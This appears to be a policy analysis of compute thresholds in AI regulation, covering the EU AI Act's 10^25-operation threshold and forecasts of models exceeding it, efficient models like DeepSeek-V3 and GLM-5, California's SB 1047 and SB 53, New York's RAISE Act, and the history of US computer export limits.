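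However, some of the reasons Article 51 gives for amending the threshold support raising it, while others support lowering it. Better hardware makes larger training runs affordable, which is a reason to raise a threshold meant to cover the most advanced models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger. For a threshold meant to cover the most advanced models, better algorithms matter only when some developers' methods are better than the leaders', because those developers can then match the best current models with a smaller run.

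Erben and colleagues, experts working for the Commission, say it is unresolved whether the threshold should give regulators early notice of what is coming or capture every model at a particular level of capability. They advise using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since tracking a fixed capability becomes harder as algorithms improve.

Lowering the threshold would also give the regulator many more models to examine. To keep matching the same capability as in December 2023, the threshold would have to be 3.7 × 10^23 operations today, even on the slower of the two assumptions above. By the end of 2023, the database that Kumar and Manning used already held 19 models above 10^24 operations and 54 above 10^23. Its coverage of smaller models is poor, so the true numbers were higher, and developers have had three more years to train such models. A regulator that can examine perhaps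 20 models in depth couldn't examine all of them that closely.

### What happened to the number between 2023 and 2026

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that by the summer of 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its broader effort to simplify EU digital law. Erben and colleagues (2025) recommended 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

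In February 2026, an internal Commission note set priorities for that year's secondary legislation under the Act. According to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the priorities included a review of the compute threshold, while the criteria for systemic risk could wait. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the following months.

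The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 51, which sets the threshold.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The threshold it began enforcing had been chosen for the models of 2023. The Commission had appointed the scientific panel's members only that June. In November the panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* doesn't mention the threshold. In December 2026 the threshold still appears to be 10^25, and the review on the February list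 has not led to an amendment.

### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast that, if the threshold stays at 10^25 operations, 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. They start with the total computation that the world will use for AI. One analysis puts its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical record suggests 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times as much weight, which yields about 4.1-fold. They assume that 40 percent of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30 percent in the next two years because companies will need more for inference and experiments.

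Next they divide each year's training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much of the total. The largest model in 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for 90 percent of all training compute. The forecast continues this pattern, with the largest model using anywhere from 5 to 50 percent of the year's total. A simulation then draws models at random in each size range until the compute for that range is used up. The medians and 90 percent intervals below come from a thousand repetitions of the simulation.

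| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row shows their alternative, a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could look up the largest training run every three months and cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. The number of models covered then hardly changes from year to year. The other rows are running totals, which exaggerates the difference. In the median forecast, 48 new models pass 10^25 in 2028, compared with 15 under the relative threshold, which is still a large difference for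 an office that has to evaluate them.

Kumar and Manning's forecast puts 23 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. To keep the total at about 25, the Commission would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. On this forecast, the 10^26 threshold recommended in 2025 is already slightly too low for a list of 10 to 20 models. Erben and colleagues do suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the size of the largest training runs.

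Hardware progress accounts for part of this growth. The 3.4-fold estimate combines 1.35-fold growth in the number of chips, 1.65-fold growth in their efficiency and 1.5-fold growth in the share of their capacity that goes to AI. Without better chips, the total would grow only about 2.0-fold a year. The forecast doesn't include algorithmic progress, which could in principle reduce the number of models above the threshold if companies used better methods to save compute. But Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to put its efficiency gains into larger models instead.

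Kumar and Manning tested their model on 2020 to 2023, and its 90 percent intervals contained every count in the database. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. The count for 2024 is a somewhat better check, since they left that year out of the fit. The model gives 23 AI models above 10^25 operations for 2024, and the database had 24, though they had set the size of that year's largest AI model by hand.

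The number of models subject to legal duties will also differ from the number trained with more than 10^25 operations. Some developers won't offer their models in Europe, and it's unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, and the forecast leaves such companies out.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its successors

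In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with openly published parameters. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so the training compute was about

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or a third of the EU's threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6.0 × 10^25 and put the model far above it.

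One can check the result against the reported chip time. DeepSeek gave a figure of about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training on Nvidia's H800. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip had to average about 340 trillion FLOP/s, roughly a third of its top speed at the usual 16-bit precision, which is plausible for a large cluster. Erben and colleagues recommend that the Commission require both calculations from every provider, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false report.

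The Act's count includes fine-tuning, which the formula leaves out. For R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 percent of the compute went into post-training. Including post-training brings the total to 4.1 × 10^24 operations, still less than half the threshold.

V3 nonetheless performed about as well as models trained with well over 10^25 operations. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 88.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 87.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.6 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It did better than both on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Kumar and Manning put GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Meta's published figures give the same amount for Llama, which is more than ten times what V3 used.

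Later open models went further. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026. Both companies published the number of active parameters and training tokens, so the same formula applies:

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | not published | not published | 3.8 × 10^25 | 49.9% |
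| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59.1% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 75.1% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 86.0% |

The Chinese developers reported their own models' scores, and GPQA has been public since 2023, so some of the improvement may come from training aimed at the benchmark. GLM-5 also reasons at length before it answers, so part of its score comes from inference compute. Inference compute is less of a concern for Kimi K2, which Moonshot released without a separate stage of long reasoning. K2 was trained with slightly fewer operations than V3 and scored 16 points higher.

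GLM-5 is close enough to the threshold that the result depends on what counts as training compute. If post-training took 20 percent of its total compute, as in the estimate for R1, the total was about 8.6 × 10^24. If it took more than about 32 percent, the total was above 10^25 and the presumption applies. The Act's recital on training compute also mentions synthetic data generation, which could raise the total further. Whether a model like GLM-5 is subject to the extra duties may depend on figures that only its developer knows.

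Whether these models count as failures of the threshold depends on its aim. If the aim is to catch models above a fixed level of danger, they clearly do. If GPT-4o needed scrutiny in 2024 because of what it could do, then so did V3, K2 and GLM-5. The answer is less clear under the Act's own definition, which compares models with the frontier, because better models were available each time. When GLM-5 came out with 86 percent on GPQA, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored above 92. The Commission could argue that GLM-5 didn't match the most advanced models and that the threshold rightly left it out. But the existence of better models would not reduce the harm a criminal could do with GLM-5.

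Raising the threshold to 10^26 would put these models even further below it and would also exclude GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold has the same weakness. At the end of 2024, the largest model in their data was still Gemini Ultra, so a tenth of the largest run was 5 × 10^24, and V3 would have fallen below that. They also tried a wider band, down to about a thirtieth of the largest run, which would have included V3 and raised the median number of new models covered each year from 14 to 16 to between 20 and 24. By 2026, however, the largest runs used more than ten times the EU's threshold, and a tenth of the compute in those runs is more than the pre-training compute of GLM-5.

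### Hard-coded limit or first filter

Before V3 appeared, Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like the EU's would fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two before, and fine-tuning and extra inference can improve a model with little additional training compute. Legislators who set a threshold assume they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and she thinks nobody can.

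One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B although it had 22 times fewer parameters and came out only seven months later. The difference in parameters overstates the saving in compute, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, a fivefold difference. That is still large for seven months, and Hooker's general point doesn't depend on this example.

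Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism, but they defend compute thresholds as a first filter, which only has to pick out models for testing, not predict accurately how dangerous they are. They expect the regulator to adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

The evidence supports Hooker's view of the link between compute and capability. Kimi K2 is a much better model than GPT-4o but used less than a tenth of its training compute, so no fixed compute threshold could have ranked them correctly. Her other prediction, that thresholds would fail to reduce risk, is harder to test because the Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months.

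The threshold has worked better as an early warning than the table suggests. Models above 10^25 operations had V3's general level of ability months before V3 did, as Pilz and colleagues would expect. A regulator that had studied GPT-4o closely in May 2024 would have known roughly what an efficient developer might release by the end of the year. But DeepSeek has no duty to test V3 or report incidents just because OpenAI's model crossed the threshold.

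A first filter should also be judged by which mistakes it makes. If it picks out a harmless model, the provider can contest the presumption with some paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, no test follows unless the Commission learns about the model some other way. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore favours a low threshold with an easy way out for harmless models. The governments and experts who wanted a change in 2025 mostly wanted a higher threshold, because they were worried about burdens on companies and the regulator's limited staff. Those constraints are real, but a higher threshold is more likely to miss a dangerous model.

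Heim and Koessler's defence also depends on someone updating the number. The Commission hasn't done so in three years, although the Act gives it the power, its own outside experts recommended a change and two of the largest member states asked for one. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust to the models being released, and combine compute with other measures of risk. An adjusting threshold would spare the Commission these decisions and keep the number of models covered manageable. It wouldn't catch DeepSeek-V3 unless it were set far below the compute used in the largest training runs, so the other measures would have to catch it.

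CERRE, a Brussels think tank, objected in 2025 to the design of the law itself. Its *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* recounts that EU lawmakers first planned to regulate AI systems by context of use, then added a parallel regime for general-purpose models based on training compute. CERRE thinks this regime may fail to capture the true level of risk, which is close to Hooker's view, and could lock in particular technologies and business models. There is less evidence for lock-in, since developers have moved quickly to sparser models and more computation at inference while the threshold was in force. If the threshold influences design at all, it probably rewards methods that keep the count low, although DeepSeek had enough reason to use less compute without the AI Act. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute encourages designs that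 comply on paper but defeat its purpose.

The Act already allows for measures other than compute. A report in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmarks. It applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few numbers, to the results of many models on a varied set of tests. The Commission could then compare a new model with the most advanced ones, regardless of its training compute. Kimi K2 would have scored well above GPT-4o on this scale.

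Such a measure can be used only once a model exists, and it is easier to cheat on than the operation count. But it would complement the count and give the Commission grounds to designate an efficient model. If the developer of an open model has already published its parameters, designation can impose duties on the developer but can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

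## California's SB 1047: 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars

California's SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. Cheaper hardware does not change a threshold based only on operations, such as the EU's, but it raises the number of operations that $100 million buys. The bill's reach would therefore have shrunk each year without any amendment.

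### From the White House to Sacramento

The number 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about their largest models and how they had tested them. Its text (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models counted and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Later laws copied the 10^26 figure, which was meant as a stopgap. The threshold for biology is a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently knew that the same number of operations can be more dangerous with some data than with others.

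The order also covered computing clusters with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. In 2024, reaching that speed took about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting arithmetic at 8-bit precision. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach the threshold, so it covers more clusters.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but a California bill had already used its 10^26 figure and cluster speed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. When it passed, the law blog Inside Global Tech noted that it drew on the executive order.

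Early versions of the bill also corrected for better algorithms. As amended in April, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer operations if one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than that many "in 2024". The year sets a baseline for algorithmic efficiency, which makes this a threshold in effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained in 2026 would qualify at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and one trained in 2027 at about 3.7 × 10^24.

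The same two words also appeared in the draft's plain operations test, where they seemed to limit the test to models trained in that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, explains that they had been left there by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to delete them.

The performance test was hard to apply. As of April 2024, nobody was known to have trained a model with 10^26 operations, so there was no benchmark score to compare with. A developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to guess how well such a model would do, and then guess how well its own model would do before training it, which is much harder than predicting an operation count.

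On the other hand, the April version let developers exempt a model before training if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, and would have no greater general capability. Combining a low threshold with an easy exemption fits Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter. By the end of June, amendments had removed both the performance test and the exemption and added the $100 million cost threshold.

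### The double test

In the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the legislature passed at the end of August, a newly trained model had to meet both conditions. Harned, a lawyer, describes them as alternatives in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, but the bill joins them, and the difference matters a great deal. A model was covered if

training operations > the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million × operations per dollar)

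If meeting either condition had been enough, the effective threshold would have been the smaller, not the larger, of 10^26 operations and the amount of compute that $100 million buys. Cheaper hardware could then never have taken a model above 10^26 operations out of the law.

The bill required developers to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so owning chips or negotiating a discount did not lower the calculated cost. It required developers of covered models to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down and follow a written safety plan. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage.

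A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on the duties of a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and they cost more than $10 million. In its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that 3 × 10^25 was close to the right number. According to OpenAI, its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A company could therefore make a safe model unsafe with a tiny fraction of the compute that would have made it responsible for the result.

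The committee responded by amending the bill to require the state's Government Operations Agency to reset both operation counts every year from January 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the old figures would stay in force.

The bill's instructions to the agency mostly aimed to cover models that posed a fixed level of danger. The definition had to apply to models that "pose significant risk" of critical harm, and the agency had to consider how much compute had been used for covered models already identified as likely to cause it. That evidence would have come only from models above the threshold, so the agency would have had to learn about efficient models below it from the scientific literature or outside experts.

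The committee had expected that the threshold might need to rise or fall. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and testing them rigorously would then make little sense once models trained with 10^28 or 10^29 existed.

The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which from January 2026 would have been adjusted annually by California's consumer price index and rounded to the nearest $100. The committee presented the fixed price as a reassurance to the bill's opponents, since only the legislature could alter it. But the committee also warned that the legislature might have to step in if training a model with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved capable of critical harm.

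### What 10^26 operations cost in 2024

That cost was already close to $100 million. Before the price entered the bill, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had published an estimate that others still cite. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, takes an H100 with a top speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, in productive use 40 percent of the time, at $2 an hour:

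2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) = 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 = $69.4 million

He then multiplies by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster failures and "general screwups", which gives $104 million. Heim and Koessler also reached the figure he had before that allowance.

The bill's cost test was sensitive to such choices, even for runs with the same number of operations. Clark also calculates the cost on the older A100, at higher utilization and $0.80 an hour, and gets $119 million before any allowance for failures. An H100 runs half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, so a developer using 16-bit arithmetic throughout would have estimated $139 million. The bill asked for a cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", and in 2024 a developer could reasonably have assessed a run of 10^26 operations as costing either more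 or less than $100 million.

### A limit that rises without an amendment

If Clark's figure of $104 million is right and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year (the long-run rate), the cost of 10^26 operations would have dropped below $100 million in about six weeks. By 2026 it would be $104 million ÷ 1.4², or about $53 million, and the law would not cover a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the limit stayed at $100 million, the smallest covered run would use about 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

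Better algorithms widen the gap. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 2026 are equivalent to 1.7 × 10^27 in 2024. The least capable model that the bill was sure to cover in 2026 would therefore have had 17 times as much effective compute as the least capable one in 2024.

In the table, the dollar limit rises with inflation starting in 2026, as the bill provides, at an assumed 3 percent a year. The operation count stays at 10^26, on the assumption that the agency does not change it.

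| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of matching a 2024 model of 10^26 | Bill's dollar limit | Operations needed to be covered | The same at 2024 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $104 million | $104 million | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $53 million | $5.9 million | $103 million | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | $27 million | $330,000 | $109 million | 4.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^28 |
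| 2030 | $14 million | $19,000 | $116 million | 8.4 × 10^26 | 6.1 × 10^29 |

The later rows assume steady growth, which isn't guaranteed, and the $19,000 figure in particular is an extrapolation, not a forecast. But as long as a dollar buys more computation each year, the limit in operations goes up, whatever the exact rate.

Consumer-price indexing makes this slightly worse. The index tracks what households pay for things like rent and food, which has little to do with the price of computation. Computation usually gets cheaper while consumer prices rise, so indexing raises the dollar limit when it should fall to keep tracking a fixed level of danger. At 3 percent inflation, indexing adds about 16 percent to the limit by 2030. Almost all of the eightfold rise in the table comes from cheaper computation, and the rise would have been about sevenfold without indexing.

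The dollar limit would have to fall by 29 percent a year to keep matching the cost of 10^26 operations, and it would then add nothing to the operation threshold. To keep covering models as capable as those of 2024, the dollar limit would have to fall by 76 percent a year, and the operation threshold would also have to fall.

### Why the agency could not have lowered the threshold

The agency was instructed to cover dangerous models, but its power to reset the operation count would have been useful mainly for covering fewer of them. A model had to exceed both the operation count and the dollar limit. In 2027, when the agency's first figures were due, exceeding the dollar limit would have required about 2.8 × 10^26 operations on the table's assumptions. If the agency had found that models trained with 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, and had cut the count to 10^25,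 the law would have covered the same newly trained models as with 10^26. Raising the count to 10^27 would have reduced the number covered.

The agency would at first have had a little more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $31 million in 2024, well above the $10 million limit, so the operation count determined which companies were covered. The agency could have lowered it somewhat and brought in more companies. By 2027, though, $10 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the count would have little effect.

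Cheaper computation would also have affected the bill's definition of "derivatives", the modified copies of a model for which the original developer had duties. The final text defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this excludes every copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would be nearly all of them. This was probably a drafting accident, since the June version of the clause had no price in it. On the literal reading, the range of fine-tuning that qualified would have narrowed each year as $10 million bought more operations. During 2027, $10 million would have become enough to buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and after that no fine-tuned copy could have counted as a derivative.

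The penalties also depended on the price of computation. For a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the maximum penalty would have fallen from $104 million in 2024 to $53 million in 2026.

All of this assumes that the price of computation keeps falling, which it doesn't do in a chip shortage. On the long-run trend, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would cost about $80 million and fall below the bill's $100 million threshold. If a shortage had pushed the price per operation back to its 2024 level, the same run would cost $156 million and be covered, though the model would be no more dangerous. A developer planning a run of this size would have to follow the rental market to find out whether it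 had legal duties, although the bill at least settled that question at the start of training.

### What a cost threshold does well

Training cost is a better measure of a developer's resources than of its model. If the law used only the 10^26-operation threshold, it would cover a $14 million training run by 2030, which a moderately successful start-up could afford. Adding the $100 million threshold exempts companies that can't spend that much on a single run, however cheap computation becomes. Lawmakers don't have to update the threshold to protect small companies, which is an advantage because they are usually slow to update rules in this field.

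A cost threshold also suits the aim of covering models near the frontier better than a fixed operation count, because the leading developers' budgets keep growing. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Dividing that growth by 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware implies that spending grew about 2.9 to 3.6 times a year. As hardware gets cheaper and the threshold allows more compute, the models that drop out of coverage come from companies well behind the leaders, whose runs stay far above the threshold.

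But the limit rises much too slowly to keep up with the frontier. In two years it would rise 1.9-fold while the largest runs grew at least 16-fold, so the law would still cover more and more models that were no longer among the most advanced. A dollar limit would have to roughly triple every year to keep pace. Consumer prices are the wrong index for this aim too, in this case because they rise too slowly.

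The bill therefore combined a price test, which suited the frontier-relative aim, with an agency whose instructions reflected the fixed-danger aim. If the two had conflicted, the price test would have taken precedence.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting to size as a measure of risk (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model. Its strict rules would have applied to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He did not cite erosion of the dollar limit as a reason.

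The evidence since then supports Harned on small models. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-5 were each trained with less than a tenth of the bill's 10^26 operations. Even in 2024, he could point to an experiment in which six openly available models worked on answers together and beat GPT-4o on a chat benchmark, although none of them was anywhere near the threshold. It isn't clear how to count the operations behind such a group for legal purposes.

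This is a weaker argument for a veto, though. If small models can be dangerous, the natural remedy is a lower threshold or an additional capability test, which the April version of the bill included. The veto left both small and large models as unregulated as before. Newsom's complaint about where people use a model applies more to harms like biased decisions than to the mass-casualty weapons the bill addressed, since someone who wants to build a weapon won't register a high-risk use.

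Newsom also insisted that any framework had to "keep pace with the technology itself". His message doesn't mention that the bill required an agency to update the operation count every year. It also doesn't mention that the fixed dollar limit would, in practice, have kept the agency from lowering the threshold, which would have been a better argument for his position than the ones he gave.

### SB 53: revenue instead of training cost

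A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a successor with the same compute threshold. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill has no training-cost test, so a model above the threshold stays above it however cheap computation becomes.

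SB 53 protects small companies with a revenue threshold. Every developer of a frontier model has to publish basic information when it releases one and report serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, also has to publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes this split as a way to focus the compliance work on the largest AI companies.

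Separating the two tests removes the main defect of SB 1047. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2026. If the long-run trend holds, the compute costs about $64 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered the model. SB 53 imposes the full set of duties on this company, but only the light ones on a start-up that trains the same model.

The revenue test misses a research company that has several billion dollars from investors but nothing to sell yet. Such a company can train as large a model as anyone, but it isn't a large frontier developer under the law. The $500 million threshold is also fixed, with no adjustment for inflation. More companies will pass it as the AI business grows, and that growth has no particular connection with how dangerous their models are.

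The legislature stated openly in the law's findings that it wanted legislation to track the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it. It also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This warning repeats the objection Newsom raised the year before.

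California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes that keep "frontier model" to models at the frontier of development and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. It must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result, criteria that favour an operation count over a benchmark.

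But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. SB 1047 would have let its agency change the operation count directly, though the bill's dollar limit would have blocked most reductions. SB 53 has no such limit, but it doesn't give any agency that power. Because the department is told to follow the frontier in its review, it will probably recommend a higher number.

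### New York's RAISE Act and distillation

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, reused SB 1047's two conditions. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, so it shared SB 1047's weakness to cheaper computation. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if their training compute cost more than $5 million.

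New York's clause addresses a gap that Harned had described for the EU, where a company could keep a large teacher model off the market and sell only a student trained with less than 10^25 operations. The clause covers a student that gets its capability from a large teacher, regardless of how many operations the student's own training took.

The distillation rule is still only a partial correction. It doesn't cover a developer that gets the same result through better data or a better design. The $5 million limit also weakens over time, as the larger one does. At Clark's 2024 price it corresponded to about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, and two years later, on the long-run trend, to about 9.4 × 10^24. A student model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations would therefore have been covered in 2024 but not in 2026. The act also depended on someone being able to show that distillation had taken place, which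 is hard if the developer collected the teacher's outputs without permission.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The amendments replaced a test of how much a company had spent on training compute with a test of whether its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Federal policy takes a different approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to coordinate on assessing how advanced models might be used in cyberattack and cyber defence. Assessing what a model can do captures efficiency gains from every source, but like the benchmark measure proposed for the EU, it can't be done until the model is finished.

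### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that lawmakers regulate frontier AI developers instead of individual models. A company's yearly spending on AI research and development could determine whether the law applies. SB 53's revenue test is a step in this direction, but it applies only to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

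If the threshold were $1 billion a year in research spending, a company above it would have the full set of duties for all its models, including a small one distilled with 10^24 operations, which is well below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's 10^26. A company with no revenue would be covered too if it spent that much of its investors' money. Nobody would have to decide whether synthetic data or reinforcement learning counts towards a model's training compute. The threshold would also count spending on the experiments that produce better algorithms.

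A research-spending limit handles efficiency gains well as long as they happen inside large companies, but it misses a small company that catches up. Magic matched a leading open model for roughly half a million dollars, and a developer like that could stay far below any limit meant for the leaders. Lowering the limit enough to cover it would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies, most of which will never train a dangerous model.

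A fixed limit on research spending would also need adjusting. It would have to rise with the leaders' budgets if it were meant to cover only them, or fall if it were meant to mark a fixed level of danger, because the same capability needs less research money once others have published the methods.

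## Export controls on computers and chips: a performance limit revised many times

The thresholds in Europe and California are a few years old, but the United States has limited computer exports by performance for more than three decades. A fast computer can help a foreign government design nuclear weapons or break codes, so exporters needed a licence to sell one above the limit to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. Presidents revised it seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

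### From 195 to 190,000

The limit was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a measure of speed like FLOP/s. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace it back to 1992, when the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS. In September 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that he would raise this to 2,000, the level industry lobbyists had sought, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. Japan, the other big manufacturer, objected and agreed only to 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) put that figure into effect in February 1994.

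From January 1996, the limit depended on the buyer's country. Close allies could buy any computer without a licence, and countries such as Iran could buy almost none. For about 50 countries in between, including China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The table shows the civilian limit, which also applied to military buyers from August 2000.

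| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Computers at about that level |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Machines that a study for the government expected to be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight-processor Pentium machines expected in July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Machines built from the chips that industry expected to make within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor machines expected in early 2001 |
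| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clusters of personal computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors |

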